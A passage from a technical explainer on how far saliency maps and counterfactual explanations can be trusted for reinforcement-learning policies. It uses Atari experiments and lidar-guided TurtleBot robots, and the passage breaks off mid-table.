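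Maps can also change when the input hardly does. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) altered photographs in ways that people could not see and that left the classifier's prediction the same, yet the saliency maps highlighted quite different parts of the image. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. It moves the image along the boundary between two classes, which changes the gradient's direction without changing the predicted class.

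Something similar can happen to a lidar robot without an attack. If the slowed robot's first two readings change from 0.9 and 0.95 metres to 0.93 and 0.92, its speed rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, but its gradient map changes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Both maps are faithful, because the policy responds to whichever surface is nearest. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* likewise says of its own results that the gradient at the altered image correctly measures sensitivity there, so the methods are not necessarily broken.

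An investigator who relies on the map from a single logged scan might blame one surface for slowing the robot, when sensor noise of a few centimetres determined which of two surfaces the map highlighted. Recomputing the map for many copies of the scan, each with realistic sensor noise added, would show that the two surfaces are interchangeable.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even an exact map can leave a simple question about behaviour unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the full change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline have both properties.

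The theorem lets someone pick any score φ for input j, and any pattern of behaviour g for small changes to that input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, it contains a model f that has both:

Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = φ, and f(x′) = g(x′ⱼ) whenever |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ δⱼ

Here Φ is the attribution method, μ is the baseline, and δⱼ sets the range of the small changes. These methods also use the model's output far from the actual input, at the baseline and on the way to it. Changing the function there can produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near the input, so the score places no limit on that behaviour.

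On a robot with one beam, Policy A drives at 0.4 metres per second when a box is 0.9 metres away, at 0.5 when the box is 1 metre away, and at 1 in open space. Policy B drives at the same speeds as Policy A at 0.9 metres and in open space, but at 0.3 when the box is 1 metre away. With a single input, completeness fixes the score at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for both policies. An engineer cannot tell from this score whether moving the box back 10 centimetres would make the robot speed up or slow down. The paper proves that, for questions like this, conclusions drawn from the scores alone can be no better than random guessing.

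The result requires models that *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes as complex functions made of many linear pieces. Many neural networks have this form, so a policy with thousands of units may well qualify, but the theorem does not establish how often training produces anything as odd as policy B. It also does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. The gradient separates the two policies because it is positive for A and negative for B, although it gives a blank map when the robot is stopped. Running the policy once with the box at 1 metre also distinguishes them.

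*Sum-of-Parts* proves that even for much simpler functions, a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make separate scores fail, and it proposes scoring groups instead. Beams that hit the same box form such a group. The stopped robot moves only when all three of its beams are clear, so no three separate scores can add up to the right answer for every combination of cleared beams. But a single score of 1 for the whole box exactly describes the effect of removing it.

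## From a highlighted region to a claim about behaviour

A saliency map scores pixels or laser beams, but people who look at one usually draw conclusions about objects, intentions or habits, such as that the robot noticed the pedestrian, was heading for the gap, or watches doorways. None of these conclusions follows from the scores alone, even when the map is faithful.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) trained policies to play the video game Pong. The policies scored highly, and their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the opponent's paddle was made invisible and left in play, the policies could no longer even catch the ball. They had learned to rely on that paddle, which is a good guide to where the ball is because the computer opponent constantly follows the ball.

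High saliency scores on the opponent's paddle mean that the policy's output depends on those pixels. They don't show which property of the paddle matters (its height, speed or colour) or how the policy uses it. A person looking at the map would probably find the highlighted paddle unremarkable, since good players watch their opponents.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check the claims about behaviour that they base on saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about how a policy behaves, all of them on Atari games. The 11 papers made 46 claims. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the policy was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 were accompanied by any further experiment.

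The 46 claims are unevenly spread across the 11 papers. According to the appendix, 17 come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, and the three tested claims come from two papers. Counted by paper, 2 of the 11 include some kind of check, which is a little better than 3 of 46 but still poor.

Annasamy and Sycara, who made two of the tested claims, ran two easy tests, either of which could have proved them wrong. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man policy had memorised its route, so they added an extra pellet right beside a path it had followed in training. The policy left the pellet uneaten and repeated the same moves. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The policy kept firing from the left, as before, and failed to clear them.

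Some other claims would be hard to test. Yang and colleagues wrote that a policy for the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance", because its saliency map shifted from the cars to a counter when 13 cars remained. Another paper stated that a policy had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could falsify such a claim.

### Writing a claim so that it can fail

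Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim into one form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the policy has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

An object is "salient" here if the region around it has a high average score. Each of the three slots, X, R and B, can be wrong independently of the others. Anyone can check X on the map. If the policy has learned R, the map should keep highlighting the concept when it appears elsewhere. B is a behaviour of the policy, so an observer can measure it.

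The form also makes it easier to think of a test. Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong policy that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the policy's own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that the policy was exploiting the game's predictability. Written in the form, their claim is that {own paddle} is salient, so the policy has learned {a fixed sequence of moves}, resulting in {the same winning shot}. If so, a small random change to the ball's path should spoil the shot. The survey lists the claim as untested.

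Atrey and colleagues test claims of this kind by changing the game state, which is the game's internal record of where everything is. They use ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which researchers can set the state directly, and the game then draws the frame from the changed state. Saliency methods instead alter the frame after the game has drawn it. This can produce pictures that the game would never draw, and it doesn't move any objects. For example, blurring the ball leaves it in the same place.

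The change must also leave the concept in question intact. A mirror image of a gap in a wall is still a gap, so a policy that recognises gaps should recognise this one. Atrey and colleagues call moving the player while testing something else a "fat-hand" intervention, because it disturbs other relevant things too.

An engineer can create a counterfactual for a lidar robot by moving a box in a simulator and recomputing the whole scan. In the new scan, the box hides a different stretch of wall, and the stretch behind its old position becomes visible. Editing the readings by hand can easily produce a scan that no real arrangement of the box and wall would give.

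### The tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. A popular explanation of skilled play is that policies learn to aim for tunnels. Atrey and colleagues had a frame whose saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support this explanation. In their template, the claim is that {bricks} are salient, so the policy has learned to {identify a partially complete tunnel}, resulting in {manoeuvring the paddle to hit the ball towards it}.

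They shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the policy recognised tunnels in general, the tunnel should have been about as salient in its new position as in the old one, but its salience fell when it moved left and rose when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern still did not return.

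This is good evidence against a general representation of tunnels, but the policy may still have a narrower habit, such as aiming at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. The experiment also measured only salience. Atrey and colleagues do not report where the policy sent the ball after the change, so the claim about behaviour remained untested.

### The score display

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the policy might be using the score to guide its route. This is plausible in a game that runs the same way every time, because each score then corresponds to a particular point in the routine.

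They altered the score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with a random number every few steps, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results of 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps. The alterations all reduced the total reward, by different amounts, usually because the player died early. The salience of the score over time hardly differed from that in the unaltered game.

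The map correctly showed that the score mattered, because altering the score damaged the policy's play. But salience was nearly the same at several different levels of performance, so nobody could have predicted from the map what the policy would do. For maps made by masking whole objects, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in salience, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's main text reports all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, whereas its appendix lists all but one as significant.

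The drop in performance is also harder to interpret than it looks, because a score that starts at 3,000 and counts down is outside the training distribution. Some of the early deaths may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Changing the game state guarantees that the game can render the resulting image, but not that anything similar appeared in the policy's training.

### The enemies

The Amidar enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. The obvious claim is that the policy has learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoids them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and salience of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved the enemies closer or further away and measured the salience again. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and salience across the five enemies. A negative number means closer enemies were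 brighter.

| How the map was made | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Masking whole objects | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blurring patches | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience did not depend substantially on distance. In the blurring results, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer during ordinary play, so an engineer with only recordings would have found modest support for a link between salience and distance. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the pattern mostly disappeared, though one enemy kept a weak correlation of −0.13. Something else that varies with distance during play, perhaps the part of the maze, may have produced the original pattern.

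As with the tunnel, the experiment did not measure the behaviour in the claim. The policy may well have avoided nearby enemies, but the inference from the map failed.

### A robot said to watch nearby pedestrians

Roboticists make similar claims. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a policy that assigns an attention weight to each person in a crowd. In one crowded moment, the policy gave the highest weight to the person most likely to come closest to the robot soon, a high weight to the nearest person, and low weights to two people walking away. Chen and colleagues concluded that the network was good at reasoning about people's relative importance. The policy reached its goal without a collision in all or nearly all of 500 simulated tests per setting, but the claim about the weights rests on that one moment, and they report no test in which they moved only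 one person.

Suppose an engineer sees saliency maps like this and concludes that nearby pedestrians are salient, so the policy has learned to identify people who are close, and the robot slows down or steers away from them as a result. To test this claim, the engineer could pause a simulation while a pedestrian is in view, make one change at a time, and let the simulator recompute every sensor reading. This test is an illustration based on the Amidar experiment, not a published study.

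| Change in the simulator | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Same person, direction and walking speed, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres | Whether distance matters at all |
| Person at 2 metres, walking towards the robot, across its path or away | Whether approach matters more than distance |
| A pillar of the same width in place of the person | Whether the robot treats people differently from other obstacles |
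| The same distances on the robot's left and right | Whether the response depends on where the person appears |

At each step, the engineer records the person's salience and the robot's speed and turning commands. The person's approach towards the robot, rather than their distance from it, could plausibly explain these measurements. *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) compared several sets of attention weights with where human operators looked. Weights based only on distance matched the operators' gaze less well than weights a network had learned from that gaze.

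The engineer needs to choose carefully between total and average salience, because the total depends on how many lidar beams hit an object. A person half a metre wide covers about 28 degrees of a scan at 1 metre but 7 degrees at 4 metres. With one beam per degree, the person's total score would be four times higher at 1 metre even if every beam had the same score. The average per beam would not change.

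Salience also need not rise steadily as the person gets closer. If the robot has already stopped for someone 1 metre away, a gradient map may be blank, as it was for the stopped three-beam robot. The person would matter most at the distance where the robot starts to brake. In Amidar, too, an enemy may matter most when the player has to choose between running away and carrying on. A linear correlation between salience and distance could miss a peak like that.

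For these reasons, the robot's commands are better evidence of its behaviour than the saliency map. If salience rises as the person gets closer but the robot neither slows nor turns, the rise in salience doesn't correspond to any action that protects the person. If the robot slows but salience stays flat, the robot does respond to distance, and the map is a poor guide to that response. The engineer should then continue the simulation as a closed-loop test and measure how close the robot comes to the person, before anyone repeats the scenario with a dummy on a test track.

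### Using maps to find hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and that explanations need other support. The maps are still valuable if they suggest hypotheses an engineer would otherwise miss.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, looked for hypotheses by comparing policies with expert human players. They trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look in frames from six Atari games, and compared its predictions with the policies' saliency maps, which were made by blurring. The average correlation was 0.17 before the policies were trained and 0.32 afterwards. During training, similarity to human gaze rose with the game score, and their average correlation was 0.81, but any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

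Guo and colleagues' analysis of failures is more useful. For five of the games, they collected 100 frames from just before the player lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and one map did not highlight an enemy that a human would have looked at. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, and in one Ms. Pac-Man frame the map highlighted the ghost but the player ran into it anyway. They call the first kind of failure bad perception and the second bad policy. An engineer would want the same distinction for a robot that hit someone, because a robot that did not respond to the person probably needs a different repair from one that responded badly.

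Human gaze, however, is a standard for judging whether a map is plausible. People remember things without looking at them, and a policy can play well using information that people ignore. Guo and colleagues accept this limit and recommend using maps to form falsifiable hypotheses, then changing the game to test them.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger case for maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues tracked how saliency changed during training and tested some of the hypotheses this suggested. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. They added up the scores on each object, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 frames. They used the same frames throughout training,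 so any change in the totals had to come from the network's weights.

In Breakout, saliency shifted early in training from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and paddle under all four learning algorithms, before play noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of total saliency rose to about 60% for policies trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn a value for each action, but stayed at about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the choice of action directly. QR-DQN reached roughly the same game score as A2C and PPO, so comparing scores would not have revealed this difference.

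The maps suggested that changing the bricks would harm the DQN and QR-DQN policies more than the A2C and PPO policies. When Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN policies lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO policies played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the policies. This control rules out the possibility that the DQN policies were simply more fragile. The experiment supports the specific warning drawn from the maps, though it does not establish what the policies used the bricks for.

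Another experiment used a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. The maps still gave this ball some of the total salience. In 100 trials per policy where the policy could reach only one ball, the policies most often went for the ball with the higher salience, but they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change which ball the policies favoured.

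A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the button whose colour appeared on a screen. The saliency scores fell more on data about the arm's own position than on its camera image, so the researchers suspected that the policy had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new policies with buttons that moved, and these had higher saliency scores on the buttons. But the new policies were much worse at the task, with an average task score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the original policies. Testing the original policies with moved buttons would have been more direct.

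Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs someone to list the objects in advance, and that it can hide relations such as distance and speed. The second limitation is a drawback for navigation because a total for "pedestrian" cannot show whether the robot responds to how close the person is or how fast the person is walking.

### Choosing which moments to look at

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people understand a policy when they also see a summary of its behaviour. They trained three Pac-Man policies with different rewards. One earned points in the normal way, another earned them only for eating power pills, and the third lost extra points when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, watched a video of five short clips for each policy.

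The study divided participants into four groups. Some saw randomly chosen clips. Others saw clips that an algorithm had selected because the policy assigned a much higher value to its best action than to its second-best, which suggests that the choice of action mattered. The algorithm also avoided clips that were too similar. Half the groups saw a green saliency map overlaid on the video.

Participants then had to say which policy in each of the three pairs played better. They also had to name up to three objects that mattered most to each policy, gaining points for correct choices and losing them for wrong ones.

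| What participants saw | Better player identified | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| Selected clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Selecting the clips significantly improved performance on both tasks when no maps were shown, but adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either. The map results closest to significance were the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062) and better written descriptions of the policies' strategies with selected clips (p = 0.088). With random clips, people who saw maps did worse at naming objects. The study tested only for improvement, so it doesn't show whether this drop was more than chance.

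Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some thought a policy was good because its map highlighted many areas. They took this to mean that the policy was considering more information, but it had not yet learned which information mattered.

Better maps might have helped participants more, since Huber and colleagues found that theirs depended on the trained weights but hardly distinguished one action from another. The 17 participants with AI training who completed the comparison task did better with maps than without, but with only four or five per group this is weak evidence. Still, an engineer with hours of recordings would probably do well to find the moments when the choice of action mattered before computing any maps.

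Engineers can also form hypotheses without saliency maps. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated driver that switched to a faulty policy after a particular event, such as reaching a certain position relative to another car. Some participants looked for the event by querying the driver's behaviour, while others watched selected clips. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the event. Huber and colleagues had to infer the right answer in their study from the rewards, and they concede that a policy need not attend to the objects it is rewarded for.

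### From games to robots

According to Saulières, most experiments on saliency maps for reinforcement learning have used Atari games. Atrey and colleagues tested only two games, both of which run the same way every time, and trained their policies with a single algorithm. A policy can easily memorise a routine in a predictable game, so claims about skills such as aiming may fail more often for these policies than for a robot trained in many buildings. Remman and Lekkas's TurtleBot was trained in one arena, so it is closer to the Atari case.

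The results are therefore weak evidence of how often such claims are wrong for robots, but they do establish that the inference can fail even when the story is popular and the map looks right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the underlying problem is widespread, at least in games. It reports that policies consistently failed on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on, regardless of the training algorithm, because they had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Some of the changes were as small as a different colour.

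Testing a claim is also harder with a robot. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not suit repeated changes to a policy with memory. A language-guided robot that uses past camera views has such a policy, so moving a pedestrian in the latest image alone would contradict what the robot saw a second earlier. The engineer has to recreate the robot's whole approach with the pedestrian in the new place. ToyBox gives the exact position of every object, but a robot's log may contain only what its sensors picked up, so the engineer must reconstruct the scene before changing it.

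## Counterfactual sensor readings for obstacle avoidance

In a counterfactual search, an engineer chooses an action the policy did not take, such as driving forward at half a metre per second, and a program looks for a small change to the sensor input that would make the policy take that action. This reverses the order of a simulator test in which the engineer moves a pedestrian and then sees what the policy does.

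An engineer can check a counterfactual by running the policy once on the changed input to see whether its output changes. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) therefore describes counterfactuals as "always truthful" about the model, unlike explanations that replace it with a simpler approximation. But a search can return an input that no robot would ever receive, and some methods for images return pictures that don't change the model's output as intended.

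### The search as an optimisation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method for automated decisions about people. Someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

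Here x is the recorded input, x′ the changed one, y′ the desired output, and d the distance between the two inputs. λ sets the penalty for missing the desired output. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose the desired speed for the stopped three-beam robot, with readings of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 metres, is 0.5 metres per second. The shortest reading must then be at least 1 metre, so the beams have to lengthen by 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 metres, a total of 1.95 metres. If only one or two beams lengthen, the robot stays stopped, however large the change.

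With d as the total change in metres, the search returns these answers:

| λ | Readings found | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 (unchanged) | 0 |
| 10 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.985, 0.985, 0.985 | 0.485 |

At λ = 5, the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for changing the beam readings, so the search leaves the scan unchanged. Gradient descent starting from the recorded scan would also get stuck there at any λ, because small changes in the readings don't affect the speed. Wachter and colleagues start several runs from random inputs and keep the best result. With random readings between 0 and 3 metres, about 58% of starts have all three beams beyond half a metre, where gradient descent can reach the answer.

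For continuous commands, an engineer usually wants an action within a range, such as "forward, without turning much", and not one exact number. A suitable penalty for command j, with lower limit Lⱼ and upper limit Uⱼ, is

hⱼ(u) = 0 if Lⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ Uⱼ, and otherwise the distance from uⱼ to the nearer limit

The program adds the penalties for speed and steering and minimises

λ · [h_speed(f(x′)) + h_steering(f(x′))] + d(x, x′)

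Because this penalty is proportional to the size of the miss, the search no longer stops just short of the target. For the three-beam robot with a desired range of 0.5 to 1 metre per second, any λ above 3.9 gives readings of exactly 1 metre. The engineer should also set a range for steering. Otherwise, the answer to "why didn't it drive forward?" may be a scene in which the robot drives forward while turning hard.

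The choice of distance also affects the answer. Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. With plain squared distance, some of the answers required previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because a large change in grades counted for less than a modest change in an exam score on a wider scale. They therefore recommend

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

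where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of input k from its median in the training data. This makes it cheap to change inputs that normally vary a lot, and adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

A navigation policy needs this kind of scaling because its inputs mix metres with angles. But if a lidar beam returned its maximum range in more than half of the training scans, its median absolute deviation is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The engineer then has to set the scale by hand.

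### Several equally good answers

Suppose the three-beam robot is driving at full speed with all its readings at 3 metres, and the engineer asks what readings would have made it stop. Reducing any one reading to 0.5 metres would have been enough, so there are three answers, each with a change of 2.5 metres. An engineer who sees only the answer for the left beam might conclude that the robot responds mainly to obstacles on its left.

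Wachter and colleagues suggest presenting the different answers that the search finds from different random starts. DiCE, the software that Mothilal and colleagues developed, instead searches for k answers at once and rewards differences between them:

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The cᵢ are the counterfactuals, and det(K) is the determinant of the matrix of their pairwise similarities. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so an identical pair scores 0. A counterfactual that stops the robot by changing the left beam and one that stops it by changing the right beam differ by 5 metres in total, so that pair scores 0.97.

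If λ₂ is too large, the search also moves the counterfactuals so far from the recorded input that they are no longer small changes. DiCE lets the user choose which inputs may change and limit the range of each. An engineer could use this to keep readings between zero and the lidar's maximum range, or to hold the goal fixed.

### Why changing single readings gives noise

When a policy has many inputs, the smallest change that alters its output is often meaningless. Suppose a policy takes 180 lidar readings, and near the recorded scan each one affects the speed by only 0.02 metres per second per metre, with some raising the speed as they increase and others lowering it. Moving every reading by 5 centimetres in whichever direction raises the speed adds 180 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.18 metres per second. On a plot, the walls would look slightly rough, but no object would have appeared, moved or disappeared.

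An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that alters a classifier's answer. Wachter and colleagues describe it as "a counterfactual by a different name", because both come from searching for the smallest change that alters the output. They argue that whether the changed input comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

A counterfactual search that favours changing only a few readings can still produce unrealistic lidar scans. Many policies receive only the shortest reading in each sector, so shortening a single beam is enough to create an obstacle, even though the changed scan shows only an isolated point in mid-air. Removing an obstacle requires lengthening every beam that hits it. The search will therefore tend to explain decisions by adding isolated points rather than removing whole obstacles.

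### Circles, rectangles and ray casting

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas avoid this by changing objects and computing the readings from them. As in their Shapley study, the TurtleBot3 policy took the goal's position and 180 readings, one every two degrees, but this policy was trained in randomly generated environments.

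The search places virtual obstacles, either circles or rectangles, around the robot. Each obstacle is described by six numbers: one for its type, three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. Five obstacles therefore need 30 numbers, compared with 180 for a search over the sensor readings.

The program then computes what the lidar would measure, a step called ray casting. It follows each beam outward from the sensor to the first virtual surface. For a beam at angle θ and a circle of radius r centred at (a, b), the distance is

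c = a cos θ + b sin θ − √(r² − (a sin θ − b cos θ)²)

If the number under the square root is negative, the beam misses the circle. A circle of radius 0.3 metres centred 1.5 metres ahead changes 11 neighbouring readings to between 1.20 metres in the middle and 1.33 metres at the edges. The search can't change one of these readings without changing the others to match.

Next, the program merges the virtual readings cᵢ with the recorded readings bᵢ in one of two ways. The *min_distance* method keeps the shorter reading for each beam, dᵢ = min(bᵢ, cᵢ), which is what the lidar would measure if the obstacles were in the room. The *gen_priority* method uses the virtual reading wherever a beam hits a virtual obstacle within range, even if a real surface is closer. This gives the search more freedom, but it can produce a scan in which a round object behind a wall shows through a hole in the wall exactly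 as wide as the object.

Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for the best arrangement. It starts with 100 random arrangements, runs the policy on each merged scan, and scores the resulting commands with the range penalty, plus an optional penalty for changing the scan. It rules out arrangements with an obstacle too close to the sensor. It then combines the numbers from good arrangements, randomly alters some of them, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. The algorithm needs no gradients, so it also works on a hand-written controller.

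Remman and Lekkas compared their method with DiCE in a simulated scene with a wall on each side and the goal straight ahead. They used both to find a scan that would make the robot reverse without turning much. DiCE returned a scan that looked like noise, even after they adjusted its settings to keep the result closer to the original, while their own method returned a realistic scene.

The version of DiCE they used also runs a genetic algorithm, so the improvement probably came from searching over shapes. But the comparison covers a single scene judged by eye, and they acknowledge that it may favour their method, which they designed for lidar.

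### Three cases with a TurtleBot

In the first case, the robot stood in a large room with nothing in its way and the goal straight ahead, and Remman and Lekkas again asked what would make it reverse. The search took 205 seconds. They show four of the ten answers, all with an obstacle directly in front of the robot. They placed a cardboard box like the obstacle in the third answer, and the real robot began by reversing, as predicted.

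This behaviour is sensible. If the search had found that obstacles placed only behind the robot made it reverse, that would have been a reason to distrust the policy.

However, the researchers had switched off the penalty for changing the scan, so nothing kept the changes small. Each counterfactual could contain up to five obstacles, and some of them may have had no effect. An engineer can check which ones matter by deleting one obstacle at a time and running the policy again.

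In the second case, the researchers tried to make the robot crash. When a large box stood in front of it, the robot reversed to the left. They searched for a scene that would make it drive forward instead, and chose one with more obstacles in front, which they admit does not seem logical. When they put a small box slightly to the right of the large one, the robot started forward. It then edged forward and backward, turned right and drove around both boxes without hitting them.

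The counterfactual correctly predicted the first action but not the outcome, because it describes the policy's response to a single scan and the robot receives a new scan as soon as it moves. Explaining a whole manoeuvre requires searching over sequences of actions.

Another, simpler cause of the strange answer is that all three cases used *min_distance*, which can shorten readings but never lengthen them. The obvious explanation for the robot not driving forward is that the large box was in the way, but the search could not find this explanation because it could only add obstacles, not remove the box. It could only look for more crowded scenes in which the policy would drive forward anyway. Finding one is useful because an extra obstacle ahead should not make a robot drive towards it.

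For the stopped three-beam robot, *min_distance* would find no answer. With *gen_priority*, the search could place a virtual wall 1 metre away across all three beams, which would raise the speed to 0.5. The search still cannot remove the box, only move it farther away, because a beam that misses every virtual obstacle keeps its recorded value.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a method by Li and colleagues that removes objects from a driving scene to find which removals change the decision from "stop" to "go".

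The third case is the left-turning robot from earlier. All 100 counterfactual scans that would make it turn right past a box had obstacles only on the left. This was still true when Remman and Lekkas switched off the penalty for changing the scan, and they conclude that only an obstacle in the way would stop the policy from turning left.

This conclusion is too strong because the search was only allowed to add one obstacle. Moving the goal to the right might also have made the robot turn right, but the search never tried it. Wachter and colleagues warn against the same inference when discussing discrimination. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

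The policy also steered left in the scene used for the DiCE comparison, at 42% of its maximum turning rate, although there was no box ahead and the goal was straight in front. The robot can therefore favour the left without a box.

### Generated images

A few circles and rectangles cannot describe a camera image of a street, so most methods for images use a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. The search changes the code, and the generator turns the changed code into an image.

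Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated counterfactual frames for policies that play Atari games. One network compresses a frame into 16 numbers, and training pushes it to leave out anything that would reveal the policy's action. A generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the policy's action probabilities. To produce a counterfactual, the program searches a compressed version of the policy's internal state for a nearby point where the policy prefers another action. The generator then draws the counterfactual frame from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

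Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders images on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactuals 4.00, and images from a simplified version of the generator 1.93.

Olson and colleagues then tested whether the counterfactual images could help people identify a faulty policy. They trained one Space Invaders policy normally and another with its own ship hidden. After watching both play, 17 of 30 participants (57%) identified the faulty one. After seeing 20 counterfactuals, 27 (90%) did, and 60% could also name the fault.

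A second group of 30 saw real frames instead. For each situation, the program had searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the policy acted differently. These frames were often very different from the original, and the share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%. An engineer with a large archive of robot logs could retrieve real scans in the same way, but they would also differ greatly from the original whenever the archive had no close match.

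Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed the generated images back to the policy to check whether it chose the desired action. It did so for only 17 to 28% of the images made with Olson and colleagues' method, depending on the policy, so most of those images were not counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues point out that nothing in the older method's training directly requires the policy to choose the desired action when it sees the generated image.

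An engineer could still identify the faulty policy from the pictures. In every counterfactual for that policy, the generator left the ship where it was, which correctly suggested that the ship's position had no influence. But an engineer who used the pictures to learn what would have made a robot turn would usually have got a wrong answer.

Huber and colleagues treat generating counterfactuals as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. They sort recorded frames by the action the policy took and train a generator to move a frame from one group to another. The generated frames produced the desired action in 46 to 70% of cases. The test was slightly unnatural because these policies read four successive frames to detect motion, and the researchers gave them the same generated frame four times, so the input showed no motion.

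In a study with 81 participants, people who saw counterfactual images identified what mattered most in the decisions of an average of 1.65 out of three Pac-Man policies, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no counterfactuals. Those who saw the images were no better at choosing which policy would score more points or survive longer.

### Using a saliency map to guide the edit

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, use a saliency map to limit where the generator may make changes. They worked with Atari games and with simulated driving seen from above, in which coloured boxes represent the cars. Their generator draws all four frames that the policy reads. Its training includes the penalty

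‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − M)‖₁

where s and s′ are the original and changed images, M is a saliency map with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is again pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Changing a pixel with a saliency near 1 costs almost nothing, and changing one near 0 costs the full amount. An additional loss trains the generator to predict the saliency map of the changed image.

The table shows how much each part helped for one policy driving on a simulated highway.

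| Added to the generator's training | Desired action produced | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| Penalty outside salient areas | 81.4% | 55.5% |
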